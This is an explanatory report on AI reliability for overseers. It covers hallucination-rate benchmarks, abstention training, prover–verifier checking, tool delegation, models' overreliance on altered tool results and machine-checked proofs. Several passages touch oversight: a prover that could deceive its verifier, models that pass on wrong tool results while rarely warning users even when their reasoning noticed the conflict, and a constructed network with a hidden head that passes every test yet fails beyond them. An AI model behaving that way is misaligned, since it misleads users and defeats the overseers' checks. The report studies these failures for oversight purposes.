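Yang and colleagues compared several of these signals on mathematics problems, using Qwen3-4B. They scored how well each signal separated problems the model could solve from those it should delegate, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement among five answers scored 0.78, semantic entropy 0.75, and the lowest token probability in a single answer 0.76. Methods that used only the question and no training scored at most 0.57. After reinforcement learning, the model itself scored 0.80 before writing any answer.

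This last result is less useful to an overseer than it looks, because a mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one of five attempts was correct. A model that answers correctly one time in five would meet that standard 67% of the time, although a single answer would usually be wrong. For multiple-choice science questions, where Yang and colleagues required three correct attempts out of five, the trained model scored 0.64.

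### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. The questions cover business, law, health, science, the humanities and software. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, there are 3,000 questions, and the model must answer in its own words without tools.

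The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and questions the model declined. Correct answers are excluded, so the rate shows how often the model guessed when it should have declined, rather than the share of its answers that are wrong.

In autumn 2026 the rate differed greatly among the leading models. It was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% at high effort, its highest available setting (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon in the table below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

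The last two columns apply each rate to a hypothetical model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and gives no partial answers. They do not describe the named models, whose accuracy varies.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate | Questions answered, if 60 are right | Share of those answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | 84 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | 80 | 25% |
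| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | 64 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | 62 | 3% |

If the hypothetical model guesses wrongly on 59% of the 40 questions it cannot answer, it gives 23.6 wrong answers out of 83.6, or 28%. If it guesses wrongly on 4% of them, it gives 1.6 wrong answers out of 61.6, or about 3%.

A low rate does not guarantee reliable answers, though. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, and the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. A model that got 20 questions in 100 right and had a rate of 4% would give 3.2 wrong answers among 23.2, or 14%. Claude Fable 5.2 had almost the same selective risk with a much higher rate. At maximum effort it got 79% of the questions right, and its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it got about 12% wrong. This is about 57% of the questions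 it failed to answer correctly, but about 13% of the answers it gave.

The rate can also vary with the effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, so an overseer should test a model at the setting that people will use. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, so the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra does not show that OpenAI's models have got worse.

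### Questions that have no answer

The questions in AA-Omniscience have known answers, but people also ask questions that nobody could answer as written, such as how much change a customer should get when the price is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions, including ones with false premises, missing information, outdated information and unknown answers. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Training models to reason lowered abstention by an average of 24%, even in mathematics and science, where that training is concentrated. A carefully written instruction raised abstention but did not solve the problem.

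One plausible reason is that developers train reasoning on problems with definite answers and reward the model for reaching them, so the model gets little practice in recognising problems that have no solution. The models in the study are now well out of date, so the 24% figure is weak evidence of how large the effect is today.

Confidence signals are a poor defence here. If a model always fills in the missing price with the same plausible figure, its answers will agree across repeated runs and each step of its arithmetic will be correct.

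### Whether scoring rules cause the guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the guessing to how developers score models. Ordinary scoring never penalizes a guess, so developers who use it to choose between models will tend to choose ones that guess. On their account, this explains why later training fails to replace a model's errors with "I don't know". They argue that the errors themselves have other causes, and that some are unavoidable for facts that appear only rarely in the training text.

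An experiment by Terven and colleagues supports the argument as it applies to training. They trained some copies of three models with a reward for right answers only, and others with a penalty for mistakes. They then scored every copy using a confidence threshold t, with 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a mistake and 0 for an abstention. Averaged over thresholds of 60% and 80%, Qwen3-14B scored 0.034 on TriviaQA after training with the penalty and −0.133 without it. A model would get the second score by answering every question and getting 57% right. The penalty helped all three models on both TriviaQA and NQ-Open, but in five of the six cases the penalised model still scored below zero, so it would have scored higher by declining every question.

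The argument does less to explain the differences between commercial models. Google and OpenAI compete on many of the same public tests, yet their latest models' rates on AA-Omniscience range from 4% to 59%, so other choices the companies make must matter a great deal.

The right penalty for mistakes is also hard to set. Artificial Analysis (2025) agreed that unpenalised mistakes encourage guessing, but noted that some work, such as coding new features, benefits from attempts that might fail. AA-Omniscience's net score deducts one point for each mistake, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. An overseer who considers one error as bad as 20 abstentions needs the model to be 95% sure before it answers. A model tuned to the benchmark's score would therefore guess far too often for that overseer.

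A more basic objection is that a penalty encourages a model to decline only when it can detect that it might be wrong. The imaginary model is wrongly confident that 341 is prime, so deducting 19 points for a mistake would not change its answer.

### Training models to abstain

Developers can build penalties for mistakes into reinforcement learning, but the model may not learn to respond to them. A common method samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Under Terven and colleagues' rule, a right answer scores 0.35 and a mistake −0.65 at a confidence threshold of 65%. At 85%, they score 0.15 and −0.85, so the difference is still 1. Raising the threshold therefore changes what the model learns only if at least one of the sampled responses is "I don't know".

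Qwen3-14B models trained with varying thresholds answered 2.0 percentage points fewer TriviaQA questions at a threshold of 85% than at 65%. Control models, which saw the same thresholds in their prompts but were trained with a reward that ignored them, answered 2.2 points fewer. The models were responding slightly to the wording of the prompt, and varying the penalty had no measurable additional effect. The results varied too much to show that any of the changes to reinforcement learning improved the models' overall decisions about when to answer.

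Zhang and colleagues studied what a model learns when abstention training works by comparing the trained model with the original model answering selectively. Earlier studies had often compared methods that answered different shares of the questions. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives fewer wrong answers and the second gives more right ones, but these figures don't show which is better at choosing what to withhold, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the threshold for selective answering so that the original model answered the same share of questions as the trained one.

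They then split the selective risk r at coverage c into parts:

r = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) · D

r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. A is the number of errors that training corrected minus the number it introduced, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it declines 20 questions, 15 of which it originally got wrong, and among the other 80 it corrects five more errors than it introduces. Then c = 0.8, A = 5/80 = 0.0625 and D = 15/20 = 0.75. The formula gives 0.5 − 0.0625 − 0.1875 = 0.25, which matches the 20 remaining errors among 80 answers.

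The trained model in their comparison came from TruthRL, a method that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a mistake. They applied it to three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights and tested each on three collections of factual questions: TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA. On average, the original model would have got 84.3% of the questions that the TruthRL models declined wrong. For selective answering, the figure was 59.5% when it ranked answers by token probability and 84.6% when it used semantic entropy. So abstention training was no better at choosing which questions to decline than a good confidence score on the original model. Its remaining advantage came from A, which was positive in all nine combinations of model and collection and averaged 5.1 points, because the models had learned to answer better.

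This suggested a simpler recipe of training the model only to answer correctly, then using a probe to select which answers to release. At the same coverage as the standard TruthRL models, this recipe had an average selective risk of 26.0%, compared with 26.9% for TruthRL and 31.3% for semantic entropy on the untrained model. The lead over TruthRL is small and depends on one model. Across three versions of TruthRL, the recipe's risk was 5.1 percentage points lower on Qwen3-8B but averaged 0.3 points higher on the other two models.

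The recipe's main advantage for an overseer is that moving a threshold changes how often the system answers, whereas TruthRL fixes this during training. Even when Zhang and colleagues retrained with the reward for abstaining set at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of the nine combinations. However, separate confidence scores need maintenance, because training for accuracy often made the model's own signals less informative, especially in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe fitted afresh to the trained model still performed well.

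None of these systems would satisfy a demanding overseer. On PopQA, Qwen3-8B trained with TruthRL declined four questions in five and still got 31% of the rest wrong. The simpler recipe got 25% of its answers wrong when it answered the same share of questions.

### Having a second model challenge the answer

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) adapts the interactive proof, in which a verifier questions a more powerful prover. Here both are ordinary language models. The prover chooses an answer and supports it with three to five short claims that can each be checked separately. The verifier then accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the claim that looks weakest, which the prover must defend. This continues for up to 12 turns. The system releases an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it.

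The experiment used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover, along with a simple test of agreement.

| Condition for releasing an answer | Model calls per question | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 accepts | About 3 | 77% | 15.8% |
| Haiku accepts after at least one challenge | About 6 | 65% | 10.1% |
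| Sonnet accepts its own argument within a single response | 1 | 63% | 16.1% |
| Eight separate answers all agree | 8 | 72% | 8.5% |

Agreement had the lowest risk and answered more questions than the version with a compulsory challenge. Sedoc and colleagues describe their method as comparable to agreement at a fraction of the cost, but the three-call version has almost twice the risk. In the single-response version, Sonnet had to raise at least one challenge because it otherwise accepted its own argument every time.

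The better case for deliberation is that it catches errors that checking for agreement misses. On 12 of the questions, all eight of Sonnet's answers agreed and were wrong. The version with a compulsory challenge withheld its answer on 8 of these questions, but it also withheld 27 right answers on which all eight had agreed. When the system released only answers that passed both tests, it answered 54% of the questions and got 3.7% of those wrong.

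The method depends on a verifier with enough knowledge to generate useful questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same Sonnet and Haiku pair did worse than chance at choosing what to release. Of the answers Haiku accepted, 15.2% were right, compared with about 22% of the others. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate at all. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, did much better. It released 52% of its answers, and 59.0% of these were right, compared with 31.0% of the rest. Its selective risk was still 41%.

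Sedoc and colleagues suggest that an overseer could notice such a breakdown without knowing the right answers. But the sign they propose is the gap in accuracy between accepted and other answers, and calculating it requires an answer key. They also assume that the prover is honestly defending its best answer. A prover that set out to win the verifier's approval could defeat the method.

### Failures the tester did not anticipate

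All of these tests use questions that the tester already has an answer to or knows to be unanswerable. AbstentionBench covers only the reasons for declining that its designers thought of. AA-Omniscience keeps some questions private, and when Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the public and private questions, the net scores differed by only 0.2 points on average. This is good evidence that the models have not just memorised the public questions. But the private questions test the same kind of knowledge, so they would not reveal failures on other kinds of input.

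Testing a confidence score on material it was not fitted to comes closest to testing for surprises. Such tests have exposed serious failures, including the reversal on Humanity's Last Exam and the high error rate when Terven and colleagues moved their selector from TriviaQA to NQ-Open. In each case, however, researchers chose the new dataset and had the answers to it, whereas a deployed system can encounter new kinds of material that nobody has chosen or labelled.

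A large benchmark may, by luck, include a question that triggers an unforeseen failure. If one question in 10,000 triggers it, a random set of 3,000 has about a 26% chance of containing at least one. Even then, a single wrong answer would hardly change the hallucination rate, and someone would have to study that answer to realise it belonged to a pattern. The calculation assumes that the benchmark's questions come from the same source as users' questions. Rechecking a random sample of the system's real answers avoids that assumption.

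## Controlled tests of passing exact computation to tools

When ordinary software can do a calculation exactly, the model can pass it to a tool, so an overseer doesn't have to either accept or withhold the model's uncertain result. But the model itself has to call the tool, and the hypothetical model that relies on the Fermat test gets no sign from the test that 341 needs a tool call.

### Four steps, one of them exact

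Suppose a user asks how much a stadium earns by selling 74,829 tickets at £61.53 each. Delegation takes four steps:

1. The model recognises that the question needs exact computation.
2. It translates the question into a call, such as 74829 * 61.53.
3. The software executes the call and returns 4604228.37.
4. The model reads the result and writes £4,604,228.37 in its answer.

Only the tool's execution is exact. The model can still go wrong by estimating the product itself, mistyping a number as 74,892, dividing instead of multiplying, or dropping a digit when it copies the result. Suppose it calls the tool when it should 99% of the time, translates the problem into the right calculation 97% of the time, and copies the result correctly 99% of the time. If these chances are independent and any error makes the answer wrong, about 95% of its answers will be right, even though the tool's calculations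 are always correct.

This division of labour began in 2022 and 2023 as program-aided reasoning. In two early versions, PAL and Program of Thoughts, the model doesn't do the arithmetic itself but writes a short program that an interpreter runs.

A calculator does not help a model that has chosen the wrong calculation. In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. Adding a calculator raised the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt from 26.4% to 35.8% after training on examples, and from 50.6% to 56.6% after reinforcement learning. Without the calculator, the model often made arithmetic errors, but it also proposed combinations that missed the target. These planning errors were much more common with four numbers than with three.

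### Long chains of exact steps

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured how much a tool helps when a task needs a long sequence of exact steps. In their main test, the model sees a row of 8, 12 or 16 items and has to rearrange it into a target order by swapping neighbours. To turn 3 1 2 into 1 2 3, it can swap the first two items, which gives 1 3 2, and then the last two. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, which is 2 here. A model using chain of thought has to keep track of the whole row, and one mistake can make every later step wrong.

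On puzzles with a depth above 20, the twelve models scored between 17% and 42% with chain of thought and between 76% and 94% with an exact solver. GPT-4o went from 28.3% to 89.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 34.8% to 93.6%. Telling the models the depth in advance added only 3.6 to 6.9 percentage points, and encouraging them to reason longer added only about one.

The solver finds the entire solution, so the tool condition mainly tests the steps before and after the solver runs. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining failures, 6% to 24% depending on the model, to errors in formatting, parsing and transcription between the model and the solver. These errors were most common in small models. Accuracy with the solver also fell from 94% on the shallowest puzzles to 82% on the deepest, although the solver is equally exact at every depth. One likely reason is that deeper puzzles have longer solutions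 to copy.

The paper also derives a limit on how often a long chain can be free of errors. It assumes that if all earlier steps are right, the chance of an error at step i is ε₀ + γi/L, which grows along the chain. The chance that m steps are all right is then the product of m terms of the form 1 − (ε₀ + γi/L). Since 1 − x is never greater than e^(−x), and the numbers from 1 to m add up to m(m + 1)/2, this product is at most

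exp(−mε₀ − γm(m + 1)/(2L)).

For GPT-4o, Guo and colleagues use ε₀ = 0.02, γ = 0.15 and L = 150. The chance of an error is 2.1% at the first step and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step. For 22 steps, the exponent is −0.44 − 0.253 = −0.693, which limits accuracy to 50%. They call the depth at which accuracy falls to 50% the deterministic horizon, and it was between 19 and 31 for the models they tested. By the same formula, GPT-4o's chance of an error-free chain stays above 95% for only two steps.

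The inequality is sound, but its predictions depend on its three parameters. The researchers fitted the formula to GPT-4o's measured accuracy curve, so its agreement with that curve is not an independent test. The formula gives 77% at depth 10 and 34% at depth 30, and the measured accuracies were 78% and 34%. The data determine only the ratio of γ to L, so the separate values of 0.15 and 150 are assumptions. The limit also applies only to chains without any error, and a model that notices and corrects a mistake can still reach the right answer.

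The proposed cause is less certain than the decline itself. Guo and colleagues suggest that a model's attention spreads more thinly as its text grows, so it retrieves the current state less reliably. But they calculate that the spreading they measured accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors that the formula requires. The rest would have to come from a related quantity they did not measure.

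The models are also old. They include GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o3, and the newest is Claude Opus 4.5, so a horizon of 19 to 31 steps is a poor guide to what current models can do.

### How far current models get without a tool

Such limits have moved quickly in long multiplication. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) rate the difficulty of a problem by multiplying the total number of digits in the two factors by the number of non-zero digits, so 47 × 36 scores 4 × 4 = 16. The models they tested, from several leading companies, often had close to zero accuracy above a score of 100, roughly the level of two five-digit numbers. The models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, whether as text, images or speech, so misreading does not explain the low accuracy.

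In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave newer models much longer problems on 31 October 2026. The test had 220 sums and products, 20 at each of eleven lengths. The models had no tools and could use up to 32,768 tokens per reply, including reasoning. A product of two 20-digit numbers can score up to 1,600 on the scale used by Balter and colleagues, yet four models got every product right.

| Model | Products of 2 to 20 digits (of 120) | Sums of 10 to 100 digits (of 60) | Sums of 300 digits (of 20) | Sums of 1,000 digits (of 20) | Total (of 220) |
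|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 120 | 60 | 18 | 19 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 120 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 120 | 60 | 18 | 9 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 120 | 59 | 18 | 2 | 199 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 149 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers were finished replies in the same form as its right ones, and it had plenty of tokens left. Claude Opus 5.5's four wrong answers were also finished replies. The two models' wrong sums differed from the correct ones in 1 to 637 digits. Gemini 4 Argon made 13 errors, but in nine of them it ran out of tokens, which an overseer can easily detect. Only its other four were finished replies, so for an overseer who discards unfinished work, Gemini was about as safe as the other two models despite having the lowest score.

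These three models made all their errors on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits, so an overseer could use length as a warning sign and send every sum of more than 100 digits to a calculator. But each model was given only 180 shorter problems, and getting all 180 right is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to about 1.7% on such problems. The test also included no sums between 100 and 300 digits, where the errors may begin.

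### Checking a network one view at a time

The comparison was part of a project with a different aim, to make a network's own arithmetic exact. Sketchpad uses Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model that reads text and images, with some extra weights trained for arithmetic. Conventional code, called the runtime, lays out the problem on a grid and shows the model three cells at a time. For each view, the model outputs the result of that step, such as a digit and a carry. The runtime writes this on the grid and moves to the next view. The model receives nothing from earlier steps except what appears in the current view.

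To add 147 and 255, the runtime first shows the model a blank carry cell, a 7 and a 5. The model outputs 12, so the runtime writes 2 in the units column and carries 1. The runtime then shows 1, 4 and 5, and the model outputs 10. Finally, it shows 1, 1 and 2, and the model outputs 4. The answer is 402. Because the model works from right to left, it does not need the one-digit lookahead rule, which can only give a guess for this sum.

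Addition has only 242 possible views. The carry cell is blank or 1, and each of the other two cells is blank or one of ten digits, which makes 2 × 11 × 11 combinations. A 1,000-digit sum uses the same views as a three-digit sum, only more often. The total for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division is 2,446.

This makes it possible to check every case. Let f(v) be the model's output for view v, and T(v) the correct output. Mohsenvand proved that the model performs every calculation of every length correctly if and only if f(v) = T(v) for every view v that can come up in a correct calculation. If this condition holds, the grid stays right throughout, because it is right at the start and each step from a right grid uses a view for which the model gives the correct output. Conversely, if the model is wrong about a view that can come up, some calculation reaches that view and goes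 wrong there.

The check took 3.5 minutes on a laptop, and the model passed it on all 2,446 views. The model also solved all 220 problems in the comparison, as the theorem predicts.

The argument fails if the model can see its earlier steps, as it does in a chain of thought. At step 500 it has 499 previous steps in view, so its input is almost certainly new, and no finite list can cover all the inputs it might receive. Mohsenvand proved that for any finite set of tests, there is a network that passes them all but fails on a longer calculation. The proof starts with a network that looks up the right answer every time and adds one attention head that slightly raises the score of a wrong answer. This boost grows with the number of earlier steps in view and is set so that the wrong answer overtakes the right one only in calculations longer than any of the tests. The same network makes no errors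 if it sees only the current view.

Nothing suggests that GPT-6.1 Sol contains such an attention head, but an overseer can't rule one out by testing the model's answers, however long the test problems are. Researchers might be able to rule one out by studying the model's weights, if they understood them well enough.

Sketchpad's guarantee still depends on the theorem's assumptions that the runtime lays out problems correctly, presents only the listed views and follows correct procedures for long division and the other tasks. Mohsenvand wrote the theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, but did not formalise these properties of the runtime. However, the runtime checks at every step that the view is on the list, and no unlisted view appeared in any experiment.

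The hardware matters too, because the theorem assumes exact arithmetic and real processors round their results. On the laptop, the right output always scored at least 3.02 points above any other, so it still scores highest if rounding shifts every score by less than half of that, 1.51. Processing views in batches shifted scores by at most 1.09. But compressing an earlier version of the model turned one lead of 9.4 points into a deficit of 8.9. The certificate is therefore valid only for the setup that was checked. On a new graphics processor, the software by default rechecks only the 10% of views with the smallest leads, which is less than the theorem requires.

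Delegation does not make the other steps more exact. Mohsenvand trained a second version to hold a conversation and call the grid when needed. On held-out problems, it called the grid in 98.9% of the cases that required it, but it wrote the wrong computation for about 7% of word problems. It also solved only 49.1% of a new set of school mathematics problems, compared with 54.9% for the original model.

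For everyday arithmetic, a calculator is just as exact and far faster than Sketchpad, which typically took seven seconds for a division to ten decimal places. Building the certificate also requires the correct output for every view, so the method can't be used where nobody has an exact procedure. It is more useful as an example of how to make a system fully testable by limiting what each step can read.

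### Unnecessary calls and missed calls

Several studies from 2026 examined how well models judge when to use a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* gave six open models 2,250 tasks, including 750 easy ones that most models could do without tools. With no instructions about how often to use tools, each model made between 2,100 and 4,400 calls. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the easy tasks. Telling the models that calls were expensive usually reduced necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones. For Qwen3-4B, each call it skipped reduced accuracy by about two and a half times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones.

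Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, distinguish needing a tool from benefiting from it. A model needs the tool if its answer without one falls below an acceptable standard. The benefit is its score with the tool minus its score without it, which can be negative. They compared seven models with and without a web search tool on requests to describe people, products and other things mentioned in real chat logs, then let the models decide whether to search. The last column of the table shows the score from choosing, in hindsight, the better of the two answers to each request.

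| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Decides for itself | Share of questions searched when deciding | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.88 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.94 |

Mistral's model never searched and scored 13 points lower than when it always searched. The Llama model always searched, even when this made its answer worse. GPT-5.5 searched for about a third of the questions and scored no higher than it did without searching. The hindsight figure overstates what a better decision rule could achieve, because taking the higher of two scores also includes differences due to chance.

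Calling a tool can lower a model's accuracy even when the tool is exact. On word problems with large numbers, Llama 3.2 3B called a calculator 97% of the time and got 2% of the answers right. When it could use the calculator on only 20% of the problems, it got 14% right. Wu and colleagues report that this model often failed to make use of the calculator even on problems where it needed one.

Stronger models can also do worse on easy problems when they have tools. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) divided school mathematics problems by whether each model solved them without tools in at least half of eight attempts. Access to tools lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 98.0% to 86.5% on the problems it usually solved without them, and raised its accuracy from 11.9% to 62.9% on the others. Part of each change may be regression to the mean, because the scores without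 tools determined the groups. Even without tools, the model would tend to score lower on a second test of problems it had solved by luck, and higher on those it had missed by bad luck.

This problem does not affect the number of calls, which hardly varied with difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro made 0.86 calls per problem in the easy group and 0.88 in the hard one. Zeng and colleagues also found that Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-8B often made no calls on problems they almost never solved alone. Training may partly explain the overuse. When the researchers rewarded a model only for correct final answers, its tool use rose by 65% during training. Rewarding efficiency as well reduced calls by 61% to 67% in two models without lowering accuracy.

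Models' activations contain better information about whether they need a tool than their behaviour suggests. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, researchers applied a simple probe to each model's activations just before the model began to answer. The probe scored a task the model could not do alone above one it could 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. The range was still 83% to 96% when they compared only tasks of the same difficulty level, so the probe was not just separating easy tasks from hard ones. They then used the probe to choose an opening sentence for the model's reply, saying either that it needed a tool or that it could solve the task directly. This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

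Wu and colleagues similarly found that, for most models, activations predicted the need for a tool more accurately than the model's own statements did. Predicting whether a call would help was much harder, because this also depends on what the tool returns. Like other probes, both kinds may miss types of failure that their training examples don't include.

The rule for deferring to a person also applies to tools, where it compares the model's chance of error with the tool to its chance of error without it. A calculator takes almost no compute to run, but the chance of error with it includes mistakes in writing the call and using the result. If a model handles calls well, an overseer should accept many unnecessary calculator calls to avoid a few missed ones. The same policy would make Llama 3.2 3B far less accurate, because it handles calls badly.

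### When the tool returns a wrong result

Models also need to notice when a result is wrong. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, secretly altered the results that three kinds of tool returned to 14 models. In search results, they replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, such as naming a former German chancellor instead of the current one. When a sub-agent (another language model) summarised documents, they made one main claim false. When a tool ran the models' code, they multiplied or divided every number in the output by up to 2, and reversed the sign in half the problems.

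| Tool | Wrong result used in the final answer | The same, where the model was right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column is more worrying because the wrong results replaced answers that the models had given correctly on their own, whereas using a search result for something the model does not know is reasonable. GPT-5.4-nano got 93.6% of the calculations right without a tool, but used the altered result in 60.4% of cases when given a tool. At the other extreme, Muse Glimmer-30B did so in only 4.9%. The researchers also tried newer and larger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, on some of the search questions, and these used the wrong result about half the time.

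Some of the effect with code may come from the instructions, which told the models to use the tool. In a further test on six models, the average was 40.2% when the altered output came from the tool and 1.8% when the user supplied the same numbers in the prompt. The two conditions also differed in whether the model could call a tool, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the source.

Models that used a wrong search result or calculation warned the user in only 4.2% of their final answers, even when their reasoning included signs of a problem. For one version of Qwen3-235B, the reasoning included a mention of a conflict in 96% of the runs in which the model used a wrong calculation, and contained the correct value in 64% of them. A monitor that reads this reasoning could therefore catch most such cases. It would do much worse with GPT-5.4-mini, because only 4% of the available reasoning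 summaries included a mention of a conflict.

An ordinary code interpreter almost never multiplies two numbers incorrectly, so trusting its arithmetic is usually the right policy. When the results were unaltered, six of the models answered 99.8% of the calculations correctly. In practice, the model is more likely to write the wrong program, which the interpreter then runs correctly. The experiment suggests that models will often accept the resulting wrong answer even if they could have worked out the right one. They may be even less likely to notice this kind of error than an altered result, because the misunderstanding that led to the wrong program can also make its output look right.

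Yang and colleagues slightly reduced six models' use of wrong results by telling them to check conflicting results with further calls. The rate fell from 40.2% to 30.4% for code, from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 39.0% to 35.2% for sub-agents, with almost no loss of accuracy when the results were correct. Telling the models to compare results with what they already knew reduced the rate for search further, to 67.6%, but lowered accuracy on correct search results from 94.2% to 90.9%.

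Repeating a call is a weak check because, like repeating a question to a model, it misses consistent faults. In the code experiment, the same factor applied to every call within a problem, so a user could have exposed the fault immediately by asking for 2 + 2, but not by running the same program twice.

### Checks for each step

An overseer should not rely on the model alone to decide when to use a calculator. Software can flag questions that contain large numbers or several operations and reject any answer to them that the model gave without calling the calculator. It will miss some calculations described only in words. If the overseer has access to the model's activations, a probe that detects when a tool is needed can catch some of these. The overseer should also recalculate a random sample of the answers given without a tool, since there is no other sign of the remaining missed calls.

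Translating the question into a tool call needs the most attention, because an exact tool cannot correct a mistranslation and may make the wrong answer look more trustworthy. Software can check that every number in the call appears in the question or in an earlier result. This would catch 74,892 in place of 74,829, but not division in place of multiplication. To catch a wrong operation, a second model or a person can write the call independently and compare results, although they may misread an ambiguous question in the same way as the first model.

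An overseer can also check some answers by substituting them into the original problem. Sketchpad's algebra program does this with solutions to equations, and it rejected all 200 wrong solutions that Mohsenvand planted. By default it substitutes rational solutions into a simplified version of the equation, so an overseer should choose the stricter setting, which uses the original equation and can catch mistakes in the simplification. Neither setting can detect missing solutions.

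Execution is the easiest step to secure. The overseer can use well-tested software, regularly run calculations with known answers, and compare the results of two separate programs when an error would be serious. Web searches and sub-agents still return uncertain answers, and the overseer has to check them as answers from another source. Attaching a warning is not enough. When Yang and colleagues labelled altered search results as having low reliability, six models still used them 70.3% of the time, compared with 75.4% without a label.

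For the final step, software can insert the tool's result into the answer, or check that the number in the answer matches it. This prevents copying errors, but errors from earlier steps still reach the answer. Where the model is fairly accurate on its own, the overseer can have it answer once without the tool and compare the two results. If they disagree, the unaided answer, the tool call or the tool is wrong, and the system should report the disagreement to the overseer instead of letting the model choose a result.

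## What a machine-checked proof does and does not guarantee

A proof checker is a small program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. An overseer can therefore accept a theorem from a model whose reasoning nobody understands, provided the formal statement of the theorem means what the overseer thinks it means, which is where most of the remaining risk lies.

### Handing a proof to a checker

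Lean is a language in which people and AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs. Its proof checker, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step applies one of Lean's rules to an axiom, a definition or an earlier result. A shared library, Mathlib, defines standard objects such as continuous functions.

Whether the model found its proof by careful reasoning, by half-remembering a similar one or by luck doesn't affect whether the steps follow. Suppose the model that relies on the Fermat test tried to prove that 341 is prime. It could prove that 2^340 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 341, but the kernel would reject the next step, because a remainder of 1 does not prove that a number is prime. Someone reading an informal trace might accept the same step.

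Models can also learn from rejections. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of mathematical problems in Lean hosted by Google DeepMind, includes a fixed set of 100 statements for testing provers. Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% of them in a single response and 68% when it could run Lean and revise its work. The overseer does not need to know how many attempts failed, because repeated attempts cannot produce a proof of a false theorem. A bad confidence threshold, by contrast, can pass by luck after repeated tries.

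### Where trust remains

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) divides the process of getting from a problem to a published result into five stages, and the kernel's guarantee covers only the proof.

| Stage | What can go wrong | What the overseer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Informal problem | It is false or ambiguous | The source |
| Formal statement | It means something else | The translator |
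| Proof | A step does not follow | Nothing, because the kernel checks every step |
| Check | The surrounding software reports success without a full check, or the file assumes what it should prove | The kernel, its settings and the axioms in use |
| Reported result | The summary goes beyond the theorem | Whoever wrote the summary |

An error in the source survives all the later stages, even if the translation is accurate. One problem in the test collection ProverBench gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)^n, where u = y − 2x. The correct formula is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)^n.

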